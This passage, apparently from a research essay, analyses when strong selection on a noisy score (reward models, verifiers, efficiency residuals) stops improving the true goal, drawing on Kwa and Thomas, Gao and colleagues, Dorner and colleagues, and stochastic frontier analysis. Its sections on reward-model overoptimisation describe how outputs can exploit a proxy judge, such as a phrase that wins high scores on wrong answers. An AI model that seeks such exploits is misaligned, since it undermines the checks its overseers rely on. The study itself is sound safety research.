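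The small rise in the last row is real. Among poor candidates, the error is normal and unrelated to the goal, so the theorem for thin tails applies within that group, and the expected goal approaches the group's maximum of 0.4. The same limit would hold if only one candidate in a million were poor, because the exponent in the normal density depends on (u/σ)² at high scores. The group with the larger standard deviation therefore eventually supplies nearly all the winners, however bad its members are.

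How soon this happens depends on how different the standard deviations are. If the poor candidates' errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the two groups would be equally common at a score of 2.2, which takes a pool of about 13 billion to reach. At 0.22, they would be equally common at a score of 7, where a candidate from either group would have to have an error of 30 standard deviations. In theory any difference spoils the limit, but a chooser would notice only a large one.

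The standard deviation of the error can also change gradually. Suppose it falls in a straight line from 0.4 for a worthless candidate to 0.1 for a perfect one. Every candidate then needs an error of 3.33 standard deviations to score 1.33. Below that score, better candidates need less unusual errors than worse ones, and above it the reverse is true. The expected goal is 0.82 at a score of 1, 0.61 at 1.33 and 0.12 at 2. As the score rises further, the expected goal tends to zero, its minimum, even though the errors are normal and unbiased. However, reaching a score of 2 takes about 28 million candidates.

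If good candidates have more variable errors, selecting for high scores favours them, and the true value of the selected candidates approaches its maximum. Kwa and Thomas expect that more complicated or more heavily optimised plans will have larger effects on the world and be harder to evaluate. They add that some very good plans might be easier to evaluate, since a computer can check a formal proof efficiently. This can be dangerous for someone who simply takes the highest score, because a judge who scores the best plans accurately never overrates them, so the highest scores go to plans the judge can't evaluate well.

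### A counterexample in the comments

Drake Thomas, who wrote the post with Kwa, suggested in the comments that independence might not be essential. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised by a theorem showing, roughly, that catastrophic Goodhart doesn't happen if the goal is reasonably well behaved and the error is light-tailed at every value of the goal.

A comment on the post offers a counterexample in which the goal V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If the error had variance 4 at every value of V, the expected goal would be a fifth of the score and would rise without limit as the score increased. The comment suggests that in the counterexample the expected goal tends to 0 instead.

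The true limit is 1. A candidate outside the noisy range scores u only if its goal is u, and the density of that falls like exp(−u²/2). A candidate with a goal of 1 needs an error of u − 1, whose density falls only like exp(−(u − 1)²/8). At high scores, then, nearly all candidates come from the noisy range. Within that range, Bayes' rule weights each v by

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/8),

in which the only factor that involves both u and v is exp(uv/4). This is the same tilt towards high goals that normal error always produces, and it grows stronger with the score. It pushes the goal to the top of the noisy range, just as it pushed the goal to 0.4 in the two-group example.

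The expected goal approaches its limit slowly. It is 0.88 at a score of 2 and falls to 0.29 at 4, as candidates with noisy scores replace those with accurate ones. It then climbs to 0.56 at a score of 10, 0.77 at 20 and 0.91 at 50. Someone who plotted only the scores up to 4 could easily guess that the limit was 0. No reply in the thread corrects the figure.

The comment's main point still holds, because the expected goal does not grow without limit. Reducing the errors on excellent candidates to zero made the result of selection much worse. According to the comment, the success of selection under light-tailed error is fragile because it depends on the judge overrating good candidates as much as bad ones.

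The correction affects what the example refutes. Kwa and Thomas use "catastrophic" to mean that the expected goal returns to its average, which is 0 here. The limit of 1 is above that average, so the example doesn't refute Thomas's conjecture as he worded it. But a small change to the example does: if the noisy range runs from −2 to −1 instead, the same calculation gives a limit of −1, which is below the average.

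### Errors that grow as the goal falls

Kwa and Thomas also set the exercise of finding a goal and an error such that the error averages zero at every value of the goal, but strong selection drives the goal's expected value down without limit. The solution in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* uses an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative and grows very fast as the goal gets worse. This method works for any goal that has a finite mean and no lower bound.

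In a simpler version, the goal V is uniform between 0 and 1, and the judge's score is V plus or minus 1/V, with equal probability. The judge's error averages zero at every value of V, and its size never exceeds 1/V. But only candidates with V below about 0.101 can score above 10, so the average V of those that do is about 0.05. For scores above 100, it is about 0.005. As the score threshold rises, the average V approaches 0, because only candidates with lower and lower V can exceed the threshold.

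Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a similar result for an example in which the overall error follows a power law. Their goal is exponential with mean 1, so it has a floor at 0 and no ceiling. The error always exceeds some positive number η, and for a candidate with goal v,

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v × ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x above η.

When v is small this probability falls slowly, so large errors are common among poor candidates and rare among good ones. Averaging over all candidates gives P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1). They show that the expected goal above a high threshold t is

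E[V | U > t] ≈ (η/t)^(b−1),

which tends to the floor. The result doesn't depend on the missing ceiling. With a goal that is uniform between 0 and 1 and the same rule for the error, the expected goal falls to 0 in the same way.

Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that the goal falls faster when b is larger, meaning when the error's tail is lighter. With η = 1 and a threshold t of 50, the expected goal is about 0.0004 if b is 3 and 0.000008 if b is 4. This reverses the usual pattern, in which heavier tails do more harm, but the reversal depends on measuring selection by the score. At high thresholds, the share of candidates that clear t is also about (η/t)^(b−1), so the expected goal is roughly equal to that share, whatever b is. Keeping the top one in 125,000 takes a threshold of about 354 if b is 3 and 50 if b is 4, and the expected goal is 0.000008 in both cases. A lighter tail therefore makes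 no difference here when choosing from a fixed number of candidates.

Checking the error's tail one quality level at a time can miss a heavy tail. In this example, for b above 2 and any fixed v above 0, the tail falls like exp(−v × (x/η)^(b−1)), which is thinner than exponential. The heavy tail appears only after mixing candidates of different quality. Unlike the ±1/V judge, this judge is biased. Every error is positive, and the errors on poor candidates are larger on average, so part of the damage comes from systematically overrating poor work.

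### Does dependence matter when both tails are light?

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that if the goal and the error are both light-tailed, the expected goal still approaches its maximum even when the two are dependent. The two-group example contradicts this. Its goal is bounded and its errors are a mixture of two normal distributions, so both are light-tailed, but the expected goal ends at 0.4 out of 1.

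Their proof covers a goal and an error that are jointly normal. In that case the error's average can shift with the goal, but its spread around that average is the same for every candidate, so the proof excludes the very feature that causes the trouble. With a the variance of the goal, b now the variance of the error and c their covariance, they find that

E[V | U > t] ≈ t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

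They also assume that a is greater than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, even the jointly normal case can fail. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the expected goal falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point of score, because this judge gives better candidates lower scores on average.

### Top performers

Denrell and Liu (2012) reach a similar conclusion about success in business in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Earlier research had shown that noise and self-reinforcing success weaken the link between performance and ability. Denrell and Liu argue that the link can reverse at the top, so that higher performance indicates lower ability.

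*A normative theory of luck* describes a model that relies on differences between contexts. In some fields, early success makes further success much more likely, so a lucky start can outweigh merit. Exceptional results tend to come from those fields, so they are evidence that luck played a large part and can even be a sign of low merit. Two older models by the organisation theorist James March have milder conclusions. In the 1977 model, competition has already removed everyone but the highly skilled, and the remaining differences in success mostly reflect luck. In the 1991 model, winning takes excessive risk, so outstanding success is better evidence of risk-taking than of good strategy. In both, expected merit probably levels off beyond some level of performance instead of falling.

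In a field with strong reinforcement, the errors are large. If ability is distributed the same way in every field, the error is still independent of the goal. As with the judge in the previous section who misread one candidate in a hundred, the very top performers can then be less able than those just below them, but those above any given level of performance are at least as able on average as a person picked at random. The top group can fall below the average only if less able people are more common in the fields where luck counts most.

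*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows a decline without any such difference between contexts. It simulates 50 firms, each with a skill of 0 or 1 and a fixed amount of luck. In every period, new firms replace the lowest-performing tenth. When luck is normally distributed, the share of highly skilled firms rises over time. When luck follows Student's t with 1 degree of freedom, the share rises at first and then falls back to nearly its initial 50%, so a firm that has survived 100 periods is less likely to be highly skilled than one that has survived 20. Independent heavy-tailed error produces this return to the average. If firms draw new luck in every period, the share rises with both kinds of luck, because survivors have then passed many separate tests rather than repeatedly passing the same one.

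Not all data show the reversal at the top. The editorial *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* summarises a study by Liu and Tsay, who compared academic publications' citation counts with academics' own ratings of their impact. The gap was widest for publications with moderately high citation counts, not for the most cited. Their explanation is that a prestigious author or a tight network can give a weak paper an early lead, but the paper's low quality limits how far that lead can grow. Citations can then overrate a weak paper by a lot, but not by enough to put it among the most cited, which are papers that had both quality and early recognition. Whether the top scorers disappoint therefore depends on how the largest errors on poor candidates compare with the largest errors on good ones, which probably differs from field to field.

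### The reward-model experiments

The best-known evidence about hard selection with a learned judge comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that the true score rose and then fell as selection got stronger. The "gold" reward model that defined the true goal had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. In the main experiments, they generated answers with a language model of 1.2 billion parameters and set the average gold score of its answers before any optimization against a proxy to 0.

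They then fitted curves to the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves were

- for best-of-n, d × (α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d × (α − β log d).

Here α measures the initial gain and β the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Selection helped less when a larger model wrote the answers, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

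Gao and colleagues connect α with the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, in which part of the selection pressure acts on noise. They expect the extremal kind to be mainly responsible for β and for the fall in the gold score. Stronger selection favours answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the proxy is less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, even when extra length no longer helps. Such a proxy makes its largest errors on answers that are far too long.

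Independent heavy-tailed error can also make the gold score rise and then fall. A better test of whether the error depended on quality is whether the gold score falls below 0, the average for a random answer, because independent error cannot take the expected goal below 0. The fitted curves do cross 0 eventually. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, it would return to 0 at about 5 million answers. The experiment stopped at n = 60,000, and the curve would have reached 0 by then only if it had peaked before about n = 32. For reinforcement learning, the curve crosses 0 at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

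The shape of the decline in data up to 60,000 candidates would hardly distinguish dependent error from a return to the average. The fitted best-of-n curve keeps getting steeper, while a return to the average has to flatten out. But in the running example with Student's t errors, plotted against the same d, the fall also gets steeper up to about 10,000 candidates and flattens only after that. The fitted curve also can't keep falling forever if answer quality has a minimum. The case for dependent error therefore rests less on the fitted curve than on how reward models learn and on the light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues found when they measured open reward models.

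Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results in the setting used for WebGPT. The accuracy curves of Hsu and colleagues have the same shape and don't depend on a gold model, which matters because a gold model isn't a person. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to human judgement. They also warn that their design leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

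### Is "goal plus error" only a relabelling?

The error X is defined as the score U minus the goal V, so the decomposition U = V + X may not explain anything when the error depends on the goal. If the score is unrelated to the goal, the formula still holds, but X falls by one point for every point that V rises, cancelling it. It would be misleading to describe this as a judge who perceives quality and then makes a mistake.

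In the discussion of their post, Kwa and Thomas accepted part of this. They called the subtraction a choice of notation and conceded that it may be more natural to treat each candidate as a pair of numbers, a goal and a score. One critic called independence a very specific assumption and asked in what realistic situations it would arise. One of the post's authors replied that the goal and the error can have separate causes. Some features of a research plan, such as a solution to a real problem, raise its rating and also make it better. Others, such as sophisticated wording or an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. If the two kinds of feature occur separately, independent error is a reasonable toy model. The critic then asked whether this was circular, since it seemed to assume independence in order to get Goodhart's law. The author said it was not, because features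 with a huge effect on the rating, such as a trick that gets the judge to type in a very large number, probably have little effect on the plan's quality.

For the error to be independent of the goal, the average score must rise by exactly one point for each point of goal, and the scores must have the same spread and shape around that average for good and poor candidates. Rescaling can sometimes fix a failure of the first condition. If the score is twice the goal plus independent noise, halving every score makes the error independent again and leaves the ranking unchanged. Rescaling can't fix a difference in spread like the one in the two-group example, where poor candidates rank highest.

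When the error depends on true quality, subtracting the maximum possible quality from a high score still gives the least error that score must contain, but predicting which answer will be selected requires the distribution of scores at each level of quality. For very strong selection, a developer needs to know how often poor answers get extremely high scores compared with good ones, which is hard to infer from the judge's average accuracy on ordinary answers.

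## The same problem in measuring how efficient firms are

Economists who measure how well firms use their resources have studied a bounded goal with an unbounded error since the 1970s. A factory can't produce more than the best use of its labour, machines and fuel allows, but luck and recording errors can push its reported output above that level. *Stochastic frontier analysis* estimates the best attainable output, called the frontier, and how far each firm falls below it. Stead, Wheat and Greene (2023) explain in *Robust maximum likelihood estimation of stochastic frontier models* that regulators use the results to compare firms and set targets for savings, which gives firms a reason to manipulate their data.

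Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, proposed the model

output = frontier − inefficiency + noise,

where inefficiency is never negative and the noise is normal. Meeusen and van den Broeck introduced the same idea in the same year. Without the noise term, every gap between a firm and the frontier would count as inefficiency, and one lucky firm could make all the others look bad.

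The frontier is the ceiling b, inefficiency is the shortfall D, and noise is the error X. A firm's residual, e = X − D, is its recorded output minus its frontier, so it corresponds to U − b, the amount by which a score exceeds the ceiling. (Papers in this field write inefficiency as u and noise as v, which have nothing to do with the scores and goals that those letters stand for here.)

Measuring firms' efficiency differs from choosing among candidates in several ways. Each firm has its own frontier, which depends on its inputs and which economists have to estimate. The usual distributions for inefficiency have no upper limit, so the goal has a maximum but no minimum. Economists also want to know the inefficiency of every firm, not just the one with the highest residual. For this they need the expected shortfall at a given score, which also determines the result of selection.

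### Predicting inefficiency from a residual

At first, economists could estimate only the average inefficiency of an industry. Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues (1982), in *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function*, showed how to estimate it for a single firm, by taking the expected value of D given the firm's residual. Their main case has normal noise with standard deviation σ_X and half-normal inefficiency, which is the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_D. Given e, the inefficiency D then follows a normal distribution cut off below zero. Before the cut, its mean and standard deviation are

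m = −e × σ_D²/(σ_D² + σ_X²) and τ = σ_D × σ_X/√(σ_D² + σ_X²).

The predicted inefficiency is the mean after the cut:

E[D | e] = m + τ × φ(m/τ)/Φ(m/τ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The second term corrects for the missing negative values.

When the residual is very negative, m is far above zero and the correction hardly matters, so the prediction is close to m. When the residual is very good, the prediction is approximately

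σ_X²/e,

which tends to zero. This is the formula for the shortfall under thin-tailed error with α = 1, because a half-normal density is level next to the frontier.

Jondrow and colleagues applied their method to 111 steam-electric power plants. They measured output in logarithms, so a small inefficiency such as 0.05 means output about 5% below the frontier. They estimated σ_D² = 0.01445 and σ_X² = 0.00326, and average inefficiency was 0.096. The plant with the best residual, 0.159, had a predicted inefficiency of 0.017 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.057). The plant with the worst residual, −0.455, had a predicted inefficiency of 0.37 (interval 0.27 to 0.47).

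Halving the best plant's predicted inefficiency would require a residual of about 0.37. Even a perfectly efficient plant would need a noise term of more than six standard deviations to reach that residual, and no real industry has enough plants to make such a draw likely.

Collecting data on more plants would improve the estimates of the frontier and of the two standard deviations, but it wouldn't shrink these intervals much, because a single residual contains limited information about a firm. Schmidt and Sickles (1984) point out in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data* that the variance of a firm's inefficiency given its residual does not vanish as the sample grows.

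Jondrow and colleagues also suggested using the most likely value of D instead of its mean. If inefficiency follows a half-normal distribution, that value is zero for every firm with a positive residual, and it was zero for 20 of the 111 plants. A regulator who used it would call all 20 fully efficient, although their expected inefficiency is positive.

### Very good residuals under five kinds of noise

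Economists later replaced the normal distribution for the noise with heavier-tailed ones, mainly because a few firms with badly recorded data can distort the results. *Robustness in Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (Stead, Wheat and Greene, 2023) reviews what happens to the predicted inefficiency of firms with extreme residuals.

- Under normal noise, a firm's predicted inefficiency goes to zero as its residual improves. (Stead and colleagues print the limits for good and bad residuals the wrong way round, but their formula gives the right ones.)
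- Under Laplace noise, Horrace and Parmeter found that predicted inefficiency is the same for all positive residuals.
- Under logistic noise, it appears to approach a limit above zero.
- Under Student's t noise, it appears to return to the industry average for very good and very bad residuals alike.
- Under a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads, it changes direction but still ends at zero for very good residuals.

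The earlier derivations for exponential and heavy tails confirm the two results that Stead and colleagues describe only as apparent. The Laplace result has a simple formula when inefficiency is exponential, as in one of Horrace and Parmeter's models. If inefficiency has mean μ and the noise has scale s, every firm above the frontier has a predicted inefficiency of μs/(μ + s). When μ and s are equal, even a firm with an excellent residual is predicted to have half the average inefficiency.

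The table shows what each kind of noise would imply for the power plants. Every row uses the estimated distribution of inefficiency and noise with a standard deviation of 0.057. The Student's t distribution has 3 degrees of freedom. In the mixture, 95% of the noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.04, and the other 5% have a standard deviation of 0.187.

| Noise | Residual of 0 | 0.159 (best plant) | 0.3 | 1 | Limit |
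|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Laplace | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Student's t | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.096 |
| Mixed normal | 0.032 | 0.066 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0 |

The five predictions are fairly close for a plant exactly on the frontier, but they differ by a factor of nearly four for the best plant in the sample. Mixed normal noise has the same limit as normal noise, yet it gives the highest of the five predicted inefficiencies for the best plant, for the same reason as in the example of the judge who misread one candidate in a hundred.

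Economists have also tried the median of D given the residual as a predictor. Stead and colleagues conclude that the choice between mean, median and mode matters less than the distribution of the noise.

### When ranking by residual is safe

A regulator who ranks firms by residual will get the same ranking as one who uses predicted efficiency if the noise is independent of inefficiency and *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Ondrich and Ruggiero gave this condition in 2001, and Stead and colleagues summarise it. In the earlier notation, log-concavity means that h(x), the rate at which the log density falls, never decreases as x grows. By the earlier formula for the slope of the expected goal, a better residual then never means a worse predicted efficiency.

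Normal and logistic noise are strictly log-concave, so a better residual always means a better predicted efficiency. Laplace noise is only weakly log-concave, because its log density is a straight line on each side of zero. With Laplace noise, ranking firms by residual and by predicted efficiency never puts two firms in opposite orders, but all firms above the frontier tie on predicted efficiency.

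Student's t noise is log-concave near the centre and log-convex in the tails, where its log density curves upwards. In the power-plant example, it becomes log-convex when the noise term exceeds 0.057. A plant with a residual above 0.057 must also have a noise term above 0.057, so in that range a better residual means a worse predicted efficiency. The plant with the best residual in the sample would rank below a plant with a residual of zero.

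The condition also assumes that every firm's noise has the same distribution. Suppose one plant has a residual of 0.10 and the usual normal noise, while a second has a residual of 0.12 and normal noise with twice the standard deviation. The first has a predicted inefficiency of 0.022 and the second 0.048, so ranking them by residual puts them in the wrong order even though all the noise is normal. *Estimating Efficiency in the Presence of Extreme Outliers* (Stead, Wheat and Greene, 2018) describes models that let the noise variance depend on a firm's characteristics. These models need a variable that indicates which firms have noisy data, and such a variable is often hard to find.

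### Growing or shrinking certainty about outliers

The noise assumption also affects how sure an economist should be about an outlier. In 2002, Tancredi compared a model with normal noise and half-normal inefficiency to one in which both had Student's t tails. A very good residual leaves almost no doubt that the firm is close to the frontier in the normal model, but Stead and colleagues report that it is basically uninformative in the Student's t model.

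They describe the distribution of inefficiency given a very good residual as completely flat in Tancredi's second model, but this can only be a loose description. The argument for long-tailed error implies that the distribution returns to that of the whole industry, which is spread out but not flat.

In the power-plant example, if the noise is normal, a plant with a residual of 1 has a 95% chance of having an inefficiency below 0.01. If the noise instead follows a Student's t distribution, with the same half-normal inefficiency, that 95% upper bound rises to about 0.20, which is not much less than the 0.24 for a plant about which nothing is known.

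Under normal noise, estimates of a firm's inefficiency become more certain as its residual gets better, but not as it gets worse. In their review, Stead and colleagues write that uncertainty falls for extreme residuals in both directions, but Jondrow and colleagues' intervals contradict this. The interval for the worst plant is more than three times as wide as the one for the best. Inefficiency has no upper limit that would narrow the range of plausible values for the worst firms, so the standard deviation of D rises to τ and stays there.

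The more sensible assumption depends on where the outliers come from. If extreme residuals mostly come from misplaced decimal points, they are almost no evidence about efficiency, and assuming Student's t noise makes the model discount them accordingly. If the firms' accounts are reliable and the noise is a sum of many small shocks, normal noise is more plausible, and a very good residual is good evidence that a firm is efficient.

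### Road maintenance in England

Data on road maintenance in England show how much the noise assumption matters. Local authorities maintain most English roads, and *Scale, quality and efficiency in road maintenance* (Wheat, 2017) was the first stochastic frontier study of what they spend on maintenance.

Stead and colleagues used 327 yearly observations from 70 authorities. They estimated the lowest attainable cost from road length, traffic, road condition, the mix of road types, wages and the price of materials. The signs reverse with a cost frontier because efficient authorities have low costs, so a good residual is a cost below the frontier. They attributed some extremely high and low reported unit costs to reporting errors. They fitted the model with normal noise and with logistic noise, keeping half-normal inefficiency in both, and later added a version with Student's t noise.

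An authority's efficiency score is exp(−E[D | e]). A score of 0.66 means that a fully efficient authority would spend about 66% as much. The log-likelihood in the last column measures how well each model fits the data, and higher values are better.

| Noise | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.225 | 0.660 | 0.918 | −189.14 |
| Logistic | 0.409 | 0.709 | 0.879 | −188.52 |
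| Student's t | 0.527 | 0.721 | 0.855 | −187.06 |

The estimated frontiers were very similar, so the authorities' residuals hardly changed. But the range of scores shrank from 0.69 under normal noise to 0.47 under logistic noise and 0.33 under Student's t noise.

The logistic model left the ranking almost unchanged. Its residuals had a rank correlation of 0.9993 with those of the normal model. Both kinds of noise are log-concave, so the rankings by efficiency score must agree just as closely. With Student's t noise, the highest and lowest scores belonged to authorities with less extreme residuals. By these estimates, the order reverses once reported costs are about 28% below the frontier. The researchers suggested that this could discourage regulated firms from under-reporting their costs, because an implausibly low figure would reduce a firm's score.

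The lowest published scores do not seem to follow from the published estimates. Under normal noise, a score of 0.225 corresponds to a residual of about 1.84, or costs more than six times the frontier. For nearly the same residual, the estimated logistic and Student's t models give scores of about 0.26 and 0.28, but the table lists 0.41 and 0.53. The published average scores also look too high, since average inefficiency is about 0.43 in both models, which implies an average score of roughly 0.66. The highest published scores agree with the estimates to within about 0.01.

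The cause is unclear. Neither predictor has an exact formula, so the researchers approximated both by simulation, which may have introduced errors. If the recalculated scores are right, changing the noise assumption lowered the best authorities' scores about as much as reported but changed the worst authorities' scores much less. The reversal at the bottom of the Student's t ranking would then begin only at a residual of about 2, just beyond the worst residual in the data.

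### How far the data can settle the noise assumption

An economist observes only the residual, which combines noise and inefficiency. The two are separated by the shape of their distributions. Noise is symmetric and inefficiency is not, so residuals skewed in the direction inefficiency would produce indicate that it is present. If the residuals happen to be skewed in the opposite direction, the standard model estimates zero inefficiency for every firm. Stead and colleagues warn that a single outlier can be enough to cause this.

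For the road data, a likelihood-ratio test comparing normal with Student's t noise gives a p-value of 0.021, which would normally be moderate evidence against normal noise. But the test treats the 327 observations as independent, and many come from the same authority in different years, so the evidence is probably weaker.

The data give even less evidence about which heavier-tailed distribution is right. The logistic and normal models have the same number of parameters, and their log-likelihoods differ by only 0.62. Student's t noise gives a log-likelihood 1.46 higher than logistic noise but adds a parameter, the degrees of freedom, which the researchers estimated at 5.2 with a standard error of 1.5. Stead and colleagues note that a Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom is a good approximation of the logistic, and seven is well within the margin of error of that estimate.

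If an authority's residual kept improving, however, its score would approach about 0.87 with logistic noise but fall back to about 0.65, the score for average inefficiency, with Student's t noise. The road data can't distinguish these cases because the scores differ substantially only at residuals more extreme than any in the sample. At the best residual in the sample, the recalculated scores are 0.87 with logistic noise and 0.86 with Student's t noise.

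This ambiguity may therefore matter little for the firms observed. It matters more to someone who extrapolates, such as a developer who checks a judge on a few hundred answers and then uses it to pick the best of a million.

Some evidence favours assuming heavier tails when in doubt. In simulations that Stead and colleagues review, a model with Student's t noise performed well when the true noise was normal, but the normal model performed poorly when the true noise was Student's t. Horrace and Parmeter found a similar asymmetry between Laplace and normal noise.

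Resistance to outliers is another reason to use Student's t noise. Stead and colleagues derived conditions under which one bad observation can have only a limited effect on the estimated frontier. Student's t noise with fixed degrees of freedom meets these conditions. Normal noise doesn't, and according to their review, neither does Laplace or logistic noise, although both have heavier tails than the normal. These are good reasons for a regulator to prefer Student's t noise when estimating a frontier from unreliable accounts, but they are not evidence that real noise has that shape far beyond the data.

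## Pass-or-fail goals and imperfect checkers

The simplest goal with a maximum has only two values. An answer to a mathematics problem is right (1) or wrong (0), and a program either does what it should or doesn't. A developer who draws n answers from a language model usually ranks them with a *checker*, also called a verifier, which may be a reward model, a second language model that grades the answers, or a set of tests. Because the goal is either 0 or 1, its expected value for the top-ranked answer is the chance that the answer is right, which is the accuracy that benchmarks report.

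### The limiting accuracy

Let p be the share of right answers among the model's answers to one question, and let g₁ and g₀ be the densities of the checker's scores for right and wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, an answer with score u is right with probability

p × g₁(u)/(p × g₁(u) + (1 − p) × g₀(u)).

Suppose that g₁(u)/g₀(u) approaches a limit r as the score rises. Dividing the top and bottom by g₀(u) then gives the limiting accuracy of best-of-n:

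pr/(pr + 1 − p).

Very strong selection therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by r. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a short proof, based on the fact that the winning score moves to the top of its range as n grows.

If right answers score 1 higher on average and the error is independent of the goal, r is the limit of f_X(u − 1)/f_X(u) as u grows, so it depends only on the error's tail. Suppose p = 0.3. With normal error, r is infinite and the accuracy approaches 1. With Laplace error of scale 1, r is e (about 2.72) and the accuracy levels off at 0.54. With Student's t error, r is 1 and the accuracy returns to 0.3, the same as for a random answer.

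When r is below 1, the limiting accuracy is below p. Independent error never makes selection worse than a random draw, but error that is wider for wrong answers can. Suppose the errors follow Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom and are twice as wide for wrong answers as for right ones. Far into the tail, the density of such errors is proportional to the cube of their width, so r is 1/8. Accuracy then falls from 30% for a random answer to about 5% for the top-scoring answer in a very large pool.

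The formula also works for a checker that only accepts or rejects, if the chooser picks at random among the accepted answers. Then r is the share of right answers the checker accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, r is 9, and for p = 0.3 the accuracy can't exceed 79%. Ten draws already bring it to 78%, and further draws only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. Similarly, when a judge gives marks from 0 to 10, only the answers with the top mark matter in a large pool, and Iyengar shows that the accuracy tends to the share of right answers among them.

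### The strict end of the ROC curve

Engineers often describe a checker by its ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which has one point for each acceptance threshold. The point's height T is the share of right answers that score above the threshold, and its horizontal position F is the share of wrong answers that do. Lowering the threshold slightly from t raises T in proportion to g₁(t) and F in proportion to g₀(t), so the slope at that point is g₁(t)/g₀(t). The strictest thresholds lie at the bottom left, where F approaches 0, and the slope there is r.

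*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves the limit in this form, with the slope at F = 0 in place of r, and finds the same limit for threshold selection. If some right answers score higher than every wrong answer, the limit is 1. The theorem assumes that the slope is finite and changes smoothly near F = 0. This excludes normal error, but Iyengar's argument covers that case and also gives a limit of 1.

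They extend the result to training. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for any answer that scores above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and its developers subtract a KL penalty from that reward. As the penalty weakens, the best model's answers approach those that threshold selection would keep. A weak checker may therefore limit a trained model's accuracy in the same way.

The usual summary of a checker's quality is the area under the whole ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. This number determines the accuracy of best-of-2 exactly. Either both answers are right, or one is right and the checker has to prefer it, so the accuracy is

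p² + 2p(1 − p) × (area under the curve).

For large pools, the area is almost useless for predicting how often the chosen answer is right. The table compares three checkers with p = 0.3, where right answers again score 1 higher on average. Their errors are normal with standard deviation 1.19, Laplace with scale 1, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 0.94. With these widths, all three rank a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, so best-of-2 picks a right answer 39% of the time with each. The other rows show the chance that an answer is right if its score is one that a fraction 1/n of candidates beat.

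| Candidates | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 54% | 59% |
| 100 | 76% | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 54% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 54% | 31% |
| Limit | 100% | 54% | 30% |

A developer who compared these checkers in pools of ten would choose the one with Student's t errors, which is the worst of the three in pools of a hundred.

Checking on more data helps only if enough of the data falls in the score range where winners lie. The winner of a pool of 1,000 answers is typically in the top thousandth by score, and a sample of 1,000 answers to a question has only one answer in that range. Estimating the slope there takes perhaps 100,000 scored answers, although a developer would only need to check whether the top hundred or so are correct.

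Dorner and colleagues prove that a checker's accuracy on small pools doesn't determine its limiting accuracy. For any checker whose limit is below 1, and any chosen pool size, there is a checker with a limit of 0 and another with a limit of 1 that both give nearly the same accuracy up to that size. For example, suppose that one answer in a million is wrong but contains a phrase that makes it score higher than any answer without the phrase. A pool of 1,000 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an answer, so a trial with pools of that size would hardly detect the effect. A pool of ten million almost always contains one, and the highest-scoring answer is then wrong. If the answers with the phrase were right instead, accuracy would approach 1 as pools grew.

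Dorner and colleagues show that if the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning its slope never increases as the threshold loosens, the accuracy of best-of-n never decreases as n grows, so it cannot fall to 0. When right answers score a fixed amount higher and the error is independent, log-concave error guarantees a concave curve. The same condition makes it safe to rank firms by residual. Even then, early results give no useful upper limit on accuracy, because accuracy that has nearly stopped rising could still approach 100% as n grows.

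### Early experiments

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, one of the first large tests of learned checkers, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI found that accuracy declined under strong selection. They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, and drew 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned language model. They labelled each solution as right or wrong by its final answer and trained a checker to predict the label. With a 6-billion-parameter checker, accuracy on new problems rose as the checker selected from more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the risk of finding wrong solutions that the checker rates highly eventually outweighs the benefit of searching.

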